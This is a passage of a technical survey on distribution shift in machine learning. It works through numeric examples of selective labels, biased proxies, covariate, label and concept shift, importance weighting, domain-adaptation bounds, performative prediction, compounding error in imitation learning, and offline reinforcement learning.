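Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution for cases where many people make the same kind of decision. For example, one judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and another 80, with cases assigned more or less at random so that both see similar people. An algorithm could then pick the ten riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and jail them instead. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all recorded, so researchers can compare them directly with the outcomes of the 80 the stricter judge released. The method works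 only for algorithms that jail more people than the lenient judge did, and it gives no information about the ten defendants she jailed.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this kind of comparison on bail decisions in New York City. They also simulated a release rule based on a model's predictions and estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. The simulated rule releases some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to assume how those people would have behaved. They checked how much the gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were more dangerous than released defendants with similar files, but no record could show whether they were.

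### Arrests and searches as evidence of something else

A police database of drug arrests is an accurate record of what the police did. As a record of drug crime, it depends on two quantities:

arrests = offences × share of offences that lead to an arrest

If one neighbourhood has ten times as many arrests as another, it may have ten times the crime or ten times the policing. Health spending is a similarly flawed measure of medical need, because it also depends on who can get care.

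Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with a separate estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and local demographics. Drug users appeared to live all over the city, but the arrests clustered in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas. A published crime-prediction algorithm, when applied to the police records, would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

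The comparison is imperfect because the survey asked about drug use and not drug dealing, people may lie about either, and an offence may not take place where the offender lives. But these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference. A model can predict arrests very well and still predict crime poorly, and retraining it on the arrests it leads to causes further problems.

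Google Flu Trends is the best-known case outside policing. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, using people's searches. The estimates came out faster than the CDC's official figures. But healthy people also search for flu symptoms after reading an alarming headline, and many winter searches have nothing to do with illness.

In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report that Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. From August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's. They partly blamed the way Google chose its search terms. Google had selected them from 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match the flu season by chance. The developers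 had already removed some such terms, which were about high-school basketball.

The other cause was that Google kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches and by showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Such changes can increase flu searches even when flu cases have not increased. Lazer and colleagues could not prove how much this contributed, because Google had not published the search terms it used.

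### Using the records anyway

Such data can still be worth using. Often nothing else is available, and the flu searches did contain useful information. Lazer and colleagues found that CDC figures from a few weeks earlier predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did, with an average error of 0.311 against 0.486, but combining the two reduced the error to 0.232.

Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that analysts of health records should model how doctors order tests instead of treating it as noise. For instance, in insurance data that contain no test results, a short gap before a repeat test suggests that the earlier result was abnormal.

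To model the recording process, an analyst needs to know what the people who made the records were responding to. In the loan example, the officer would only need to write down whether each applicant had steady work. The bank would then see default rates of 5 per cent for steady workers and 30 per cent for irregular workers among approved applicants. Applying these rates to the 60 steady and 340 irregular workers it refused gives the correct default rate of 26.25 per cent. The calculation works because the note includes everything relevant that the officer knew, and because he approved at least some people of each kind.

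Medical records often leave out relevant knowledge behind doctors' decisions. Doctors are more likely to order an HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, when they suspect diabetes, but the records may not include their reasons. *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes* (2026) examines methods that fill in missing test results with a model's predictions. These methods require assumptions about why the results are missing, but not about how good the predictions are.

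Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* that if the decision to order a test depends on the quantity it measures, no analysis of the records can recover the distribution of that quantity among untested patients without further assumptions.

Comparing hospitals does not solve the problem either. In their example, 30 per cent of patients at one hospital and 70 per cent at another have sepsis. At both hospitals, 80 per cent of septic patients and 20 per cent of the others die, and a warning flag is wrong for 10 per cent of patients in each group. Among flagged patients, 67.6 per cent die at the hospital with less sepsis and 77.3 per cent at the other, purely because more of the flagged patients there have sepsis. Someone who sees only the flags and the deaths could explain the figures equally well by assuming that the hospitals give the same kinds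 of patients different care. More records of the same sort would make the estimate of the gap more precise without showing which explanation is right.

Shahin and colleagues recommend collecting different data, such as tests that a hospital performs on every patient, or deliberately varying which patients get a test. A bank could similarly lend to 40 of its 400 refused applicants, chosen at random. About ten of them would default, giving the bank an estimate of the refused group's default rate that is typically within 7 percentage points of the true rate. A hospital can't send asthma patients with pneumonia home at random to see how many die. It has to rely on doctors who understand the disease to estimate that number, or at least to tell it that the number is high.

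## Kinds of distribution shift and what can be guaranteed under them

Whether a hospital or a bank can correct for unrepresentative records depends on how the deployment distribution Q differs from the training distribution P. Researchers classify these differences by which probabilities change and which stay the same. In the formulas below, p(x) is the probability of input x in training, and p(y | x) is the probability of label y given that input. Replacing p with q gives the corresponding probabilities in deployment.

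### Four kinds of shift

Covariate shift, as in the hospital's 34–33–33 sample, is a change in the inputs but not in their relation to the label:

q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x)

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while cases with the same label look the same as before:

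q(y) ≠ p(y), but q(x | y) = p(x | y)

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a software tool for studying shifts in health data and uses seasonal disease as its example. Flu is more common in winter, but it causes the same symptoms all year.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label:

q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x)

This happened when the Sepsis-3 definition replaced Sepsis-2 and the criteria moved from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. The two definitions could give different labels to patients with identical test results. Some writers use the term only when the inputs stay the same, but the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that in practice the inputs may change too.

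Missing support means that some cases occur in use that had no chance of occurring in training:

q(x) > 0 but p(x) = 0, for some x

A hospital would face this problem if it trained a model on adults and used it on children. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that rare cases can also cause problems. The training data for a car built for Europe may contain no Chinese road signs, but the car may also fail to learn a European sign that appears in only a few training images.

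Any of these shifts can have an outside cause, and a system can also cause them itself by changing what people do.

### One change, three explanations

The same evidence often fits several kinds of shift. Suppose 5 per cent of a clinic's patients have flu, and 80 per cent of patients with flu and 20 per cent of the others have a fever. Then 23 per cent of all patients have a fever, and 17.4 per cent of those have flu, which is the figure a model trained on the clinic's records learns. One month, the share of patients with a fever rises to 38 per cent. No flu test results are back yet, so this rise is the clinic's only evidence of a shift.

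| What happened | Kind of shift | Flu among all patients | Flu among patients with a fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original records) | none | 5% | 17.4% |
| A nearby practice started sending over its feverish patients | covariate | 7.4% | 17.4% |
| Flu season began | label | 30% | 63.2% |
| A different virus that causes fever is going round | concept | 5% | 10.5% |

If the nearby practice is the reason, the model's predictions are still correct for patients with a fever. If flu season has begun, these patients' true risk is more than three times what the model predicts. If the other virus is responsible, the predicted risk is too high.

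The flu season also fits the formula for concept shift, because the risk of flu given a fever has changed. But it helps to recognise it as label shift, because the clinic can then assume that the fever rates among patients with and without flu have stayed the same. If r is the new flu rate, the share of patients with a fever is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r). Setting this equal to 0.38 gives r = 0.3, and Bayes' theorem then gives the new risk of 63.2 per cent. The clinic can make this correction without any new test results, provided that flu season really is the explanation.

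Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that performs badly at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and attribute the problem to covariate shift, but correcting for it hardly improves performance. The two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so both the inputs and their relation to sepsis have changed. The remedy is to calibrate the monitors. Butler and colleagues conclude that developers need to know what causes the data to vary, because different causes can produce the same statistical patterns.

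### Importance weighting

The usual correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, on which classical methods for moving a model to a new distribution typically rely, according to Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*. The developer gives each training record the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

and then trains or tests on the weighted average loss. A kind of case that makes up a fraction p(x) of the training data now contributes p(x) · w(x) = q(x) times its loss, which is exactly what it contributes in use.

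Suppose 90 per cent of the patients in the training data are young and 10 per cent are old, but the model will serve equal numbers of each. It is wrong about 5 per cent of young patients and 25 per cent of old ones.

average error in training = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%

average error in use = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%

The weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a young patient and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an old one. The weighted average over the training data is 0.9 × 0.56 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 25% ≈ 15%, which is the correct figure for deployment.

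The developer needs only inputs from the deployment environment for this, not labels. A common way to find the weights is to mix equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. An input's weight is the odds that it came from deployment. In such a mixture, old patients from deployment outnumber those from training 5 to 1, so their weight is 5.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few records now count for a lot. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the effective sample size of weighted records:

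effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 records with 900 young and 100 old patients, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is about 360. This is a little too high because the rule assumes that the loss varies equally in both groups, but here it varies more among the old patients, who have the large weights. With the actual error rates, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 250 patients drawn at random in the deployment environment.

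If the 1,000 records include just one old patient, that patient gets a weight of 500 and the effective sample size falls to about 4. If they include none, the weight can't be computed because it requires dividing by zero. The developer can leave old patients out of the calculation, but the estimate then ignores half of the patients the model will see in deployment. Suppose a tenth of the patients in deployment are children, none of whom appear in the training data, and the correctly weighted error for everyone else is 15 per cent. Everyone else then contributes 13.5 percentage points to the total error. The children could add anything from 0 to 10 points, and no choice of weights will narrow that range.

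Weighting also fails under concept shift, but the failure is harder to notice because the calculation still produces a plausible answer. Suppose a new treatment changes how old patients fare, so that the model is now wrong about 40 per cent of them. The true error in use is then 22.5 per cent. The weighted estimate remains 15 per cent and looks as precise as before, because the weights depend only on the inputs and the training labels reflect the previous treatment.

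### A guarantee that does not assume covariate shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on a classifier's error that holds even under concept shift. It applies to every model in a given class, meaning the set of models that the training algorithm can choose from:

error under Q ≤ error under P + ½d + λ

The error under P is the ordinary one, which the developer can estimate from held-out records.

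The divergence d measures how much the training inputs differ from the inputs in use, judged only by how often models in the class disagree with each other. Two models may disagree in a larger or smaller share of cases in use than in training, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models in the class. In the example with young and old patients, suppose that age group is the only feature. Two models that disagree only about the old patients will disagree in 10 per cent of training cases and 50 per cent of cases in use. No other pair has a larger difference, so ½d is 0.4.

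The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint predictor, the model in the class with the lowest sum of errors under P and Q. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings, and a developer with only training data can't expect to find one that does well in deployment.

The proof takes three steps. Call the trained model h and the best joint predictor h*.

1. Whenever h is wrong in use, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the error of h under Q is at most the error of h* under Q plus the rate at which they disagree under Q.
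2. By the definition of d, they disagree under Q at most ½d more often than under P.
3. They can disagree under P only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors under P.

Adding these up gives the error of h under P, plus ½d, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to λ.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose that 5 per cent of young patients and 25 per cent of old patients have some disease, and that the model's error rates equal these shares because it predicts "healthy" for everyone. No other model based on age group alone does better in either setting, so λ is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22. The bound is then 0.07 + 0.4 + 0.22, or 69 per cent, although the true error in use is 15 per cent.

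The theorem also adds an allowance for error in estimating d from a sample, which depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible the models are. With a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the allowance at 95 per cent confidence is about 57 percentage points. With a million inputs from each, it falls to about 7. The bound is therefore more useful for showing what adaptation depends on than for certifying a particular model.

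A developer who can assume covariate shift and full support has a simpler guarantee, which Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives:

error under Q ≤ (error under P)/C

C is the smallest value of p(x)/q(x) across all kinds of case. Old patients have the smallest ratio, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the error in use is at most 7%/0.2 = 35%. When support is missing, C is zero and there is no guarantee.

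### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Unlabelled inputs from the deployment environment are often easy to collect, and they are enough to estimate d. Estimating λ also requires labels for deployment cases. Suppose that doctors adopt a broader definition of the disease before the model goes into use, so that 75 per cent of old patients count as having it instead of 25 per cent. The training records, the deployment inputs and d are unchanged, but the model's error in use is 40 per cent instead of 15 per cent, and λ is 0.27 instead of 0.22.

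The bound supports an older method, which Ben-David describes as re-expressing the inputs so that training and deployment cases look alike while the training cases remain easy to classify. This reduces d and keeps the error under P low. But the new representation might place healthy deployment patients where the sick training patients are, which would raise λ without any visible sign. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample showing that such a method is not always enough.

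Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid the problem without further assumptions. They consider three: that the two sets of inputs are similar, that some model in the class has low error in both settings, and that the shift is a covariate shift. If either of the first two is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success for any algorithm that has no labels from the deployment environment.

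An absurd example shows why covariate shift and similar inputs aren't sufficient. Suppose that every patient in training was born on an even day of the month, every patient in deployment was born on an odd day, and the models can only compare a date of birth with a cut-off. The two populations are almost indistinguishable with such models. Covariate shift also holds, because no date of birth occurs in both populations and so none can have conflicting labels. But if everyone born on an even day is healthy and everyone born on an odd day is sick, the trained model will be wrong about every patient in deployment. Only the assumption that one model in the class works for both populations rules this out. Even that assumption isn't enough if the inputs are too different. If all the training patients are young and all the patients in deployment are old, a model that works for both may exist, but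 it can't be identified from the training data.

Ben David and colleagues also found that importance weighting can backfire. They constructed pairs of tasks that look the same in the data available for training. Reweighting greatly improves the result on one task in each pair and makes it much worse on the other.

Learning can require an impractical amount of data even under very favourable assumptions. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), assumed covariate shift, required every input to be at least half as common in training as in use, and supposed that a very simple, known class contains a perfect predictor for the deployment environment. In the worst case, the number of records an algorithm needs still grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With 40 yes-or-no features there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and an algorithm needs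 at least 800,000 records, most of which can be unlabelled, to achieve 10 per cent error with 90 per cent probability. The requirement can be much lower if similar cases tend to have the same label, which is often plausible but is one more assumption about the deployment environment.

Labels from the deployment environment relax these limits. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues imagine a new email user who marks a few messages as spam. The developer can then minimise a weighted average of two errors, with weight α on the error for the user's messages and 1 − α on the error for the large archive. This average differs from the user's true error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ), so a larger α reduces the harm from any shift, including one in the labels. But a larger α also makes the result depend more on the user's few messages, so the best α depends on the divergence d and on how much data there is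 of each kind.

### Which shifts occur in practice

Much research on adapting models assumes covariate shift, so it matters how often that assumption is true. In 2023, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied this with five data sets in table form. Three came from the US census and covered income, public health insurance and moving house, and the others covered traffic accidents and taxi trips. The researchers trained models on one place or period and tested them on another. In 169 pairs, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, and in 87.2 per cent of these, concept shift accounted for over half of the loss. (The article's introduction puts the share with mainly concept shift at 80 per cent.)

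| Data | Trained on | Tested on | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips | New York | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

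Changes in the inputs were the main factor only in the comparison over time. The researchers had to create a clear example of covariate shift by changing the proportions of younger and older Californians in the data.

Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features cause the concept shift. Census records leave out many economic and political conditions that affect income and vary from place to place. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between features and income differed most for college-educated people in management, business and education jobs. The researchers expect concept shift to be less common in images and text, because a photograph or a text usually contains most of what someone needs to label it.

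Accuracy fell a lot in all 169 pairs, so they show what tends to cause large losses rather than how common each kind of shift is. The shares also depend on the method used to divide up the loss. Liu and colleagues used one from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which constructs an artificial population of inputs that are common in both settings. The method compares the model's error on that population under the old and new labels, counts the difference as concept shift, and attributes the rest of the loss to the inputs.

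In the hospital where a new treatment raised the error for old patients to 40 per cent, the overall error rose from 7 to 22.5 per cent, a loss of 15.5 points. Old patients make up only about a fifth of the artificial population, so the method that Liu and colleagues chose attributes 20 per cent of the loss to concept shift. A more common method changes the inputs first, which raises the error from 7 to 15 per cent, and then the labels, which raises it to 22.5. This method attributes 48 per cent of the loss to concept shift. Liu and colleagues' method gives the lower share here, so their result is not simply a product of a method that always favours concept shift.

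An average can also hide differences between subgroups. In this hospital, concept shift adds 7.5 points to the overall error, but it adds 15 for old patients and nothing for young ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for subgroups with large drops in performance, and then for the variables that explain those drops. A domain expert first sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop that matter.

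*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues), an August 2025 revision, extends Liu and colleagues' study to eight data sets and 172 pairs. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and training methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

There is less evidence from hospitals. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes that few public data sets cover several hospitals and that hospitals have few measurements in common. It also says that existing methods assume either a specific kind of shift or access to deployment data, and that neither assumption matches real medical shifts. Butler and colleagues write that several kinds of shift at once are "more common than not in healthcare", but this is a general judgement rather than a count.

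COVID-19 shows why the judgement is plausible. The disease changed which patients came to hospital, and until it received its own diagnosis code in April 2020, hospitals recorded cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would have had new inputs and unreliable labels at the same time. Fernández-Narro and colleagues warn of "silent failures", in which a model keeps making predictions with no warning that conditions have changed. Their tool compares data distributions across months or hospitals. It also trains a model on each batch and tests it on the others. This second check can reveal a concept shift even when the distribution of inputs stays the same, but it requires labels.

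When labels are only indirect measurements, or proxies, their relation to the features can change. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) call this supervision drift in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They studied experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that targets chosen RNA molecules in cells. Nobody had directly measured how well it worked on each target, so they calculated a score from the change in RNA levels between day 2 and day 7. They then trained models to predict this score from the RNA levels on a single day.

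In a held-out test on day 2, a linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.442 with the scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. A model trained on a different line of human cells did nearly as well, at 0.399. But when a model trained on day 2 was applied to the levels on day 7, the correlation was 0.008.

The way they built the score, as the day 7 level minus the day 2 level, may explain part of this collapse. A high reading on day 2 lowers the score, while a high reading on day 7 raises it. A model that learned to associate high readings with low scores would tend to fail on day 7 whatever the biology. Shoeibi and colleagues found the same pattern with externally recomputed labels, and they present their work as a case study rather than a measure of how often supervision drifts. They suggest checking before deployment whether each feature relates to the label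 in the same way in both settings. In their data, these relations were fairly stable between cell lines but changed sharply over time. A developer can make this check only with labels that apply to the new setting, even if those labels are indirect.

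## Systems whose actions change the data they meet

Many systems affect the cases they meet later. A bank's risk score influences how much interest a borrower pays, and a self-driving car's steering changes what its camera sees a second later. The deployment distribution Q then depends partly on the system itself, and records from before the system existed can't contain its effects. By contrast, flu season and a new hospital treatment would change a model's data whatever the model predicted.

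### Predictions that change outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. In their leading example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers its model rates as risky, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a certain group default if the bank prices their loans as though nobody would, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the interest enough to add half a point:

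default rate = 10 + 0.5 × predicted rate

The bank begins with a prediction of 0. Its records show a default rate of 10 per cent, so it trains a model that predicts 10, which is also correct for held-out records from the same period. But once the bank uses the model to set interest rates, 15 per cent default. The bank retrains on the new records and predicts 15, and then 17.5 per cent default. Further rounds give default rates of 18.75 per cent, 19.4 per cent and so on towards 20. If the bank predicts 20, then 20 per cent default, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, and retraining no longer changes the prediction.

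Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. For the general definition, write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining replaces θ with

the θ′ that has the lowest expected loss on cases from D(θ)

and the model is stable if this θ′ is θ itself. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

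Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution, the most it can move for each unit of change in θ. The loss function must curve upwards by at least γ, and its slope can't change faster than β. For squared error and a single predicted number, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the bank's case ε is 0.5, and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to 20.

Retraining can fail if people react more strongly. Suppose drivers avoid a road when they expect delays, so that the delay in minutes is 10 minus the predicted delay. If a navigation app predicts no delay, drivers fill the road and the delay is 10 minutes. After retraining, the app predicts 10, drivers avoid the road, and the next model predicts 0 again. Here ε is 1 and the predictions never settle, although a forecast of 5 minutes would be right every day. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence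 in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. If the app trains on equal amounts of data from the last two rounds, it predicts 0, 10, 5, 2.5, 6.25, 5.6 and eventually settles at 5.

A stable model's predictions match the outcomes, but another model may still have a lower loss. Suppose the bank scores each prediction by squared error, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At the stable prediction of 20 per cent, the average error is 0.16. If the bank had kept predicting 0, only 10 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted and the average error would have been 0.10. Every round of retraining looked like an improvement because the bank compared models on records that the previous model had helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable model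 and the best model are close together when outcomes respond weakly to predictions. In this case, their theorem guarantees only that the two predictions are within 50 percentage points of each other.

Applicants may also change their files in response. Someone who closes a few credit lines to look safer may be no more likely to repay. Perdomo and colleagues show that this kind of gaming is a special case of performative prediction, so a bank can use the same condition to determine when retraining will settle.

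### Copying an expert

A common way to train a system to act is to have it imitate an expert. In behaviour cloning, the developer records what the expert did in each situation and uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict those actions. But if a driving policy trained this way drifts towards the edge of the road, it encounters views that are missing from its training data because the expert never drifted. It is then more likely to make another mistake.

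Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that the imitator chooses the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets, that a task has T steps, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

imitator's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, T²ε is 100, the highest possible cost of a 100-step task. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, even though the imitator is right 99 per cent of the time on the expert's recordings.

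The square comes from an argument that *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out. Suppose that the imitator is completely lost after its first error. The chance that this error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and it costs the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps gives the expected number of lost steps, shown here for ε = 0.01:

| Steps in the task | Lost steps if each error costs one step | Lost steps if the first error is fatal | T²ε |
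|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Doubling the length of a short task roughly quadruples the loss, because the system has twice as many chances to make a mistake and each mistake can affect, on average, twice as many later steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer first trains a policy on recordings of the expert, then lets that policy control the system and records the situations it gets into. The expert states what they would have done in each situation. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process.

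One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game with a track from which the kart can fall. A policy trained only on a human player's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap of about 1,000 records per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed how to get away from an obstacle at close range.

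DAgger's guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner gets into. If the expert can recover within a step or so, u is about 1, and with ε = 0.01 the bound on the loss over 100 steps is about 1 plus the constant. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

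Robot developers still use the method. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot whose operator watches it work, takes control when it gets into trouble, and guides it back. The developers then retrain the robot on these corrections. Corrections take a lot of an operator's time, which *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) argues makes them hard to extend to many tasks and settings. It proposes that AI coding agents build experts to supply the corrections instead.

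#### When errors compound less

Later researchers found conditions under which the loss grows more slowly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) starts from the probability p that the imitator departs from the expert at least once in an episode (one run through the task). An episode can lose at most T, so the expected loss is at most Tp. This equals the T²ε bound only when p is Tε, which requires the errors to fall in as many different episodes as possible. If 1 per cent of the imitator's choices are wrong because it errs throughout one episode in 100, p is 0.01, and the expected loss in a 100-step task is at most 1, compared with 100 under the T²ε bound.

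Foster and colleagues proved that p shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded episodes, at a rate that doesn't depend on T, if four conditions hold:

- training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the usual cross-entropy;
- the set of policies the algorithm can choose from contains the expert's;
- the expert always does the same thing in the same situation;
- the policy shares its parameters across steps, as language models do.

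The expected loss then grows only in proportion to T. Under these conditions, DAgger and similar methods can't improve on the guarantee without further assumptions. The number of recordings needed can again grow with T² if each step has its own parameters or if the expert acts partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with episode length once the rewards were on a common scale.

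The kart experiment is consistent with this. Its steering was a linear function of an image 25 pixels wide and 19 high. Such a function almost certainly couldn't reproduce a human player's steering, so the second condition wasn't met.

Robots raise a further difficulty because many of their actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, which an imitator never matches exactly. If a gripper starts 1 millimetre off and its error grows by 10 per cent at each step, it is about 12 centimetres off after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially in this way. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that Foster and colleagues' setting is a poor fit for continuous control and that no change to the learning procedure alone can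 rule out exponential growth. It therefore studies two other remedies, having the policy commit to several actions at a time and collecting more varied demonstrations. Exponential growth isn't inevitable, though, since the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions and its errors didn't explode.

### Values of actions nobody tried

An imitator can at best match its expert. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better by working out from the recorded rewards which actions paid off. A common approach estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For each record of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, the algorithm updates its estimate:

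Q(s, a) ← r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The maximum causes the trouble because it includes actions that nobody took in s′, so the algorithm has to estimate their values from other records.

Suppose that ten actions are available in s′. The records contain many examples of one of them, and its estimated value of 10 is correct. Nobody tried the other nine, each of which has a true value of 8. The algorithm's estimates for these nine are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 3.

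1. The highest of the nine guesses averages about 12.5, because the maximum picks out whichever action has the luckiest error.
2. In 93 per cent of cases, at least one guess is above 10, so the algorithm prefers an untried action. It expects about 12.5 and would get 8, when it could have had 10.
3. The update copies the inflated number into the value of the action that led to s′, and later updates pass it on to earlier states. If every state adds 2.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the overestimate approaches 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25.

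A system that learned by acting would try the overrated action, receive 8 and lower its estimate, but a system trained offline gets no such correction. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the two usual responses, which are to keep the policy close to the recorded actions and to make the value estimates pessimistic.

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the best-known pessimistic method. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions with high current estimates and raises the values of recorded actions. In a simplified version of the example, suppose the term lowers each untried action's value by 4. The highest of the nine values now averages 8.5, and the algorithm picks the recorded action 81 per cent of the time instead of 7 per cent.

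Pessimism can also make the algorithm reject good actions. If one of the untried actions is really worth 13, its lowered estimate averages 9, so the algorithm will usually choose the recorded action worth 10 instead. No setting of the penalty avoids this, because nothing in the records distinguishes a good untried action from an overrated one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also covers in-sample methods such as IQL, which learn values only from recorded actions and so never take a maximum over the untried ones. These methods also depend on someone having already tried the good actions.

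Recent work suggests that bad value estimates are only part of the problem. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that a major bottleneck is policy extraction, the step that turns value estimates into a policy. Many methods train the policy to imitate the data and maximise the estimated values at the same time, which amplifies errors in the estimates and forces a compromise between high value and staying within the data. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this finding by training the policy only to imitate the data. When the system has to act, it draws several candidate actions from this policy and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. The results suggest that this is more effective.

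*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) supports the same conclusion in a study of robots that alternate between collecting a batch of data and training on it. Training the policy directly to maximise estimated values didn't improve performance on any task, while methods that separated value learning from policy training did significantly better. One reason the paper gives is that the directly trained policies adapted less well to the changing data, which is a failure to generalise.

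So the same value estimates can often yield a better policy. Errors in the estimates still matter, because choosing the highest-rated of several candidate actions favours overrated ones, although the candidates all resemble actions in the data. With errors of the same size as before, the largest overestimate among nine candidates is about 1.5 standard deviations, and among 100 it is about 2.5. *Decoupling Policy Extraction* notes that if good behaviour is missing from the data or extremely rare, this directly limits how well the policy can do.

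### Recorded and interactive driving tests

An open-loop test is an inexpensive way to evaluate a driving model on recorded drives. At each moment the model receives the view from the expert driver's camera and predicts a steering angle, which the tester compares with the expert's. The recording continues along the expert's route whatever the model predicts. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its steering affects what it sees next.

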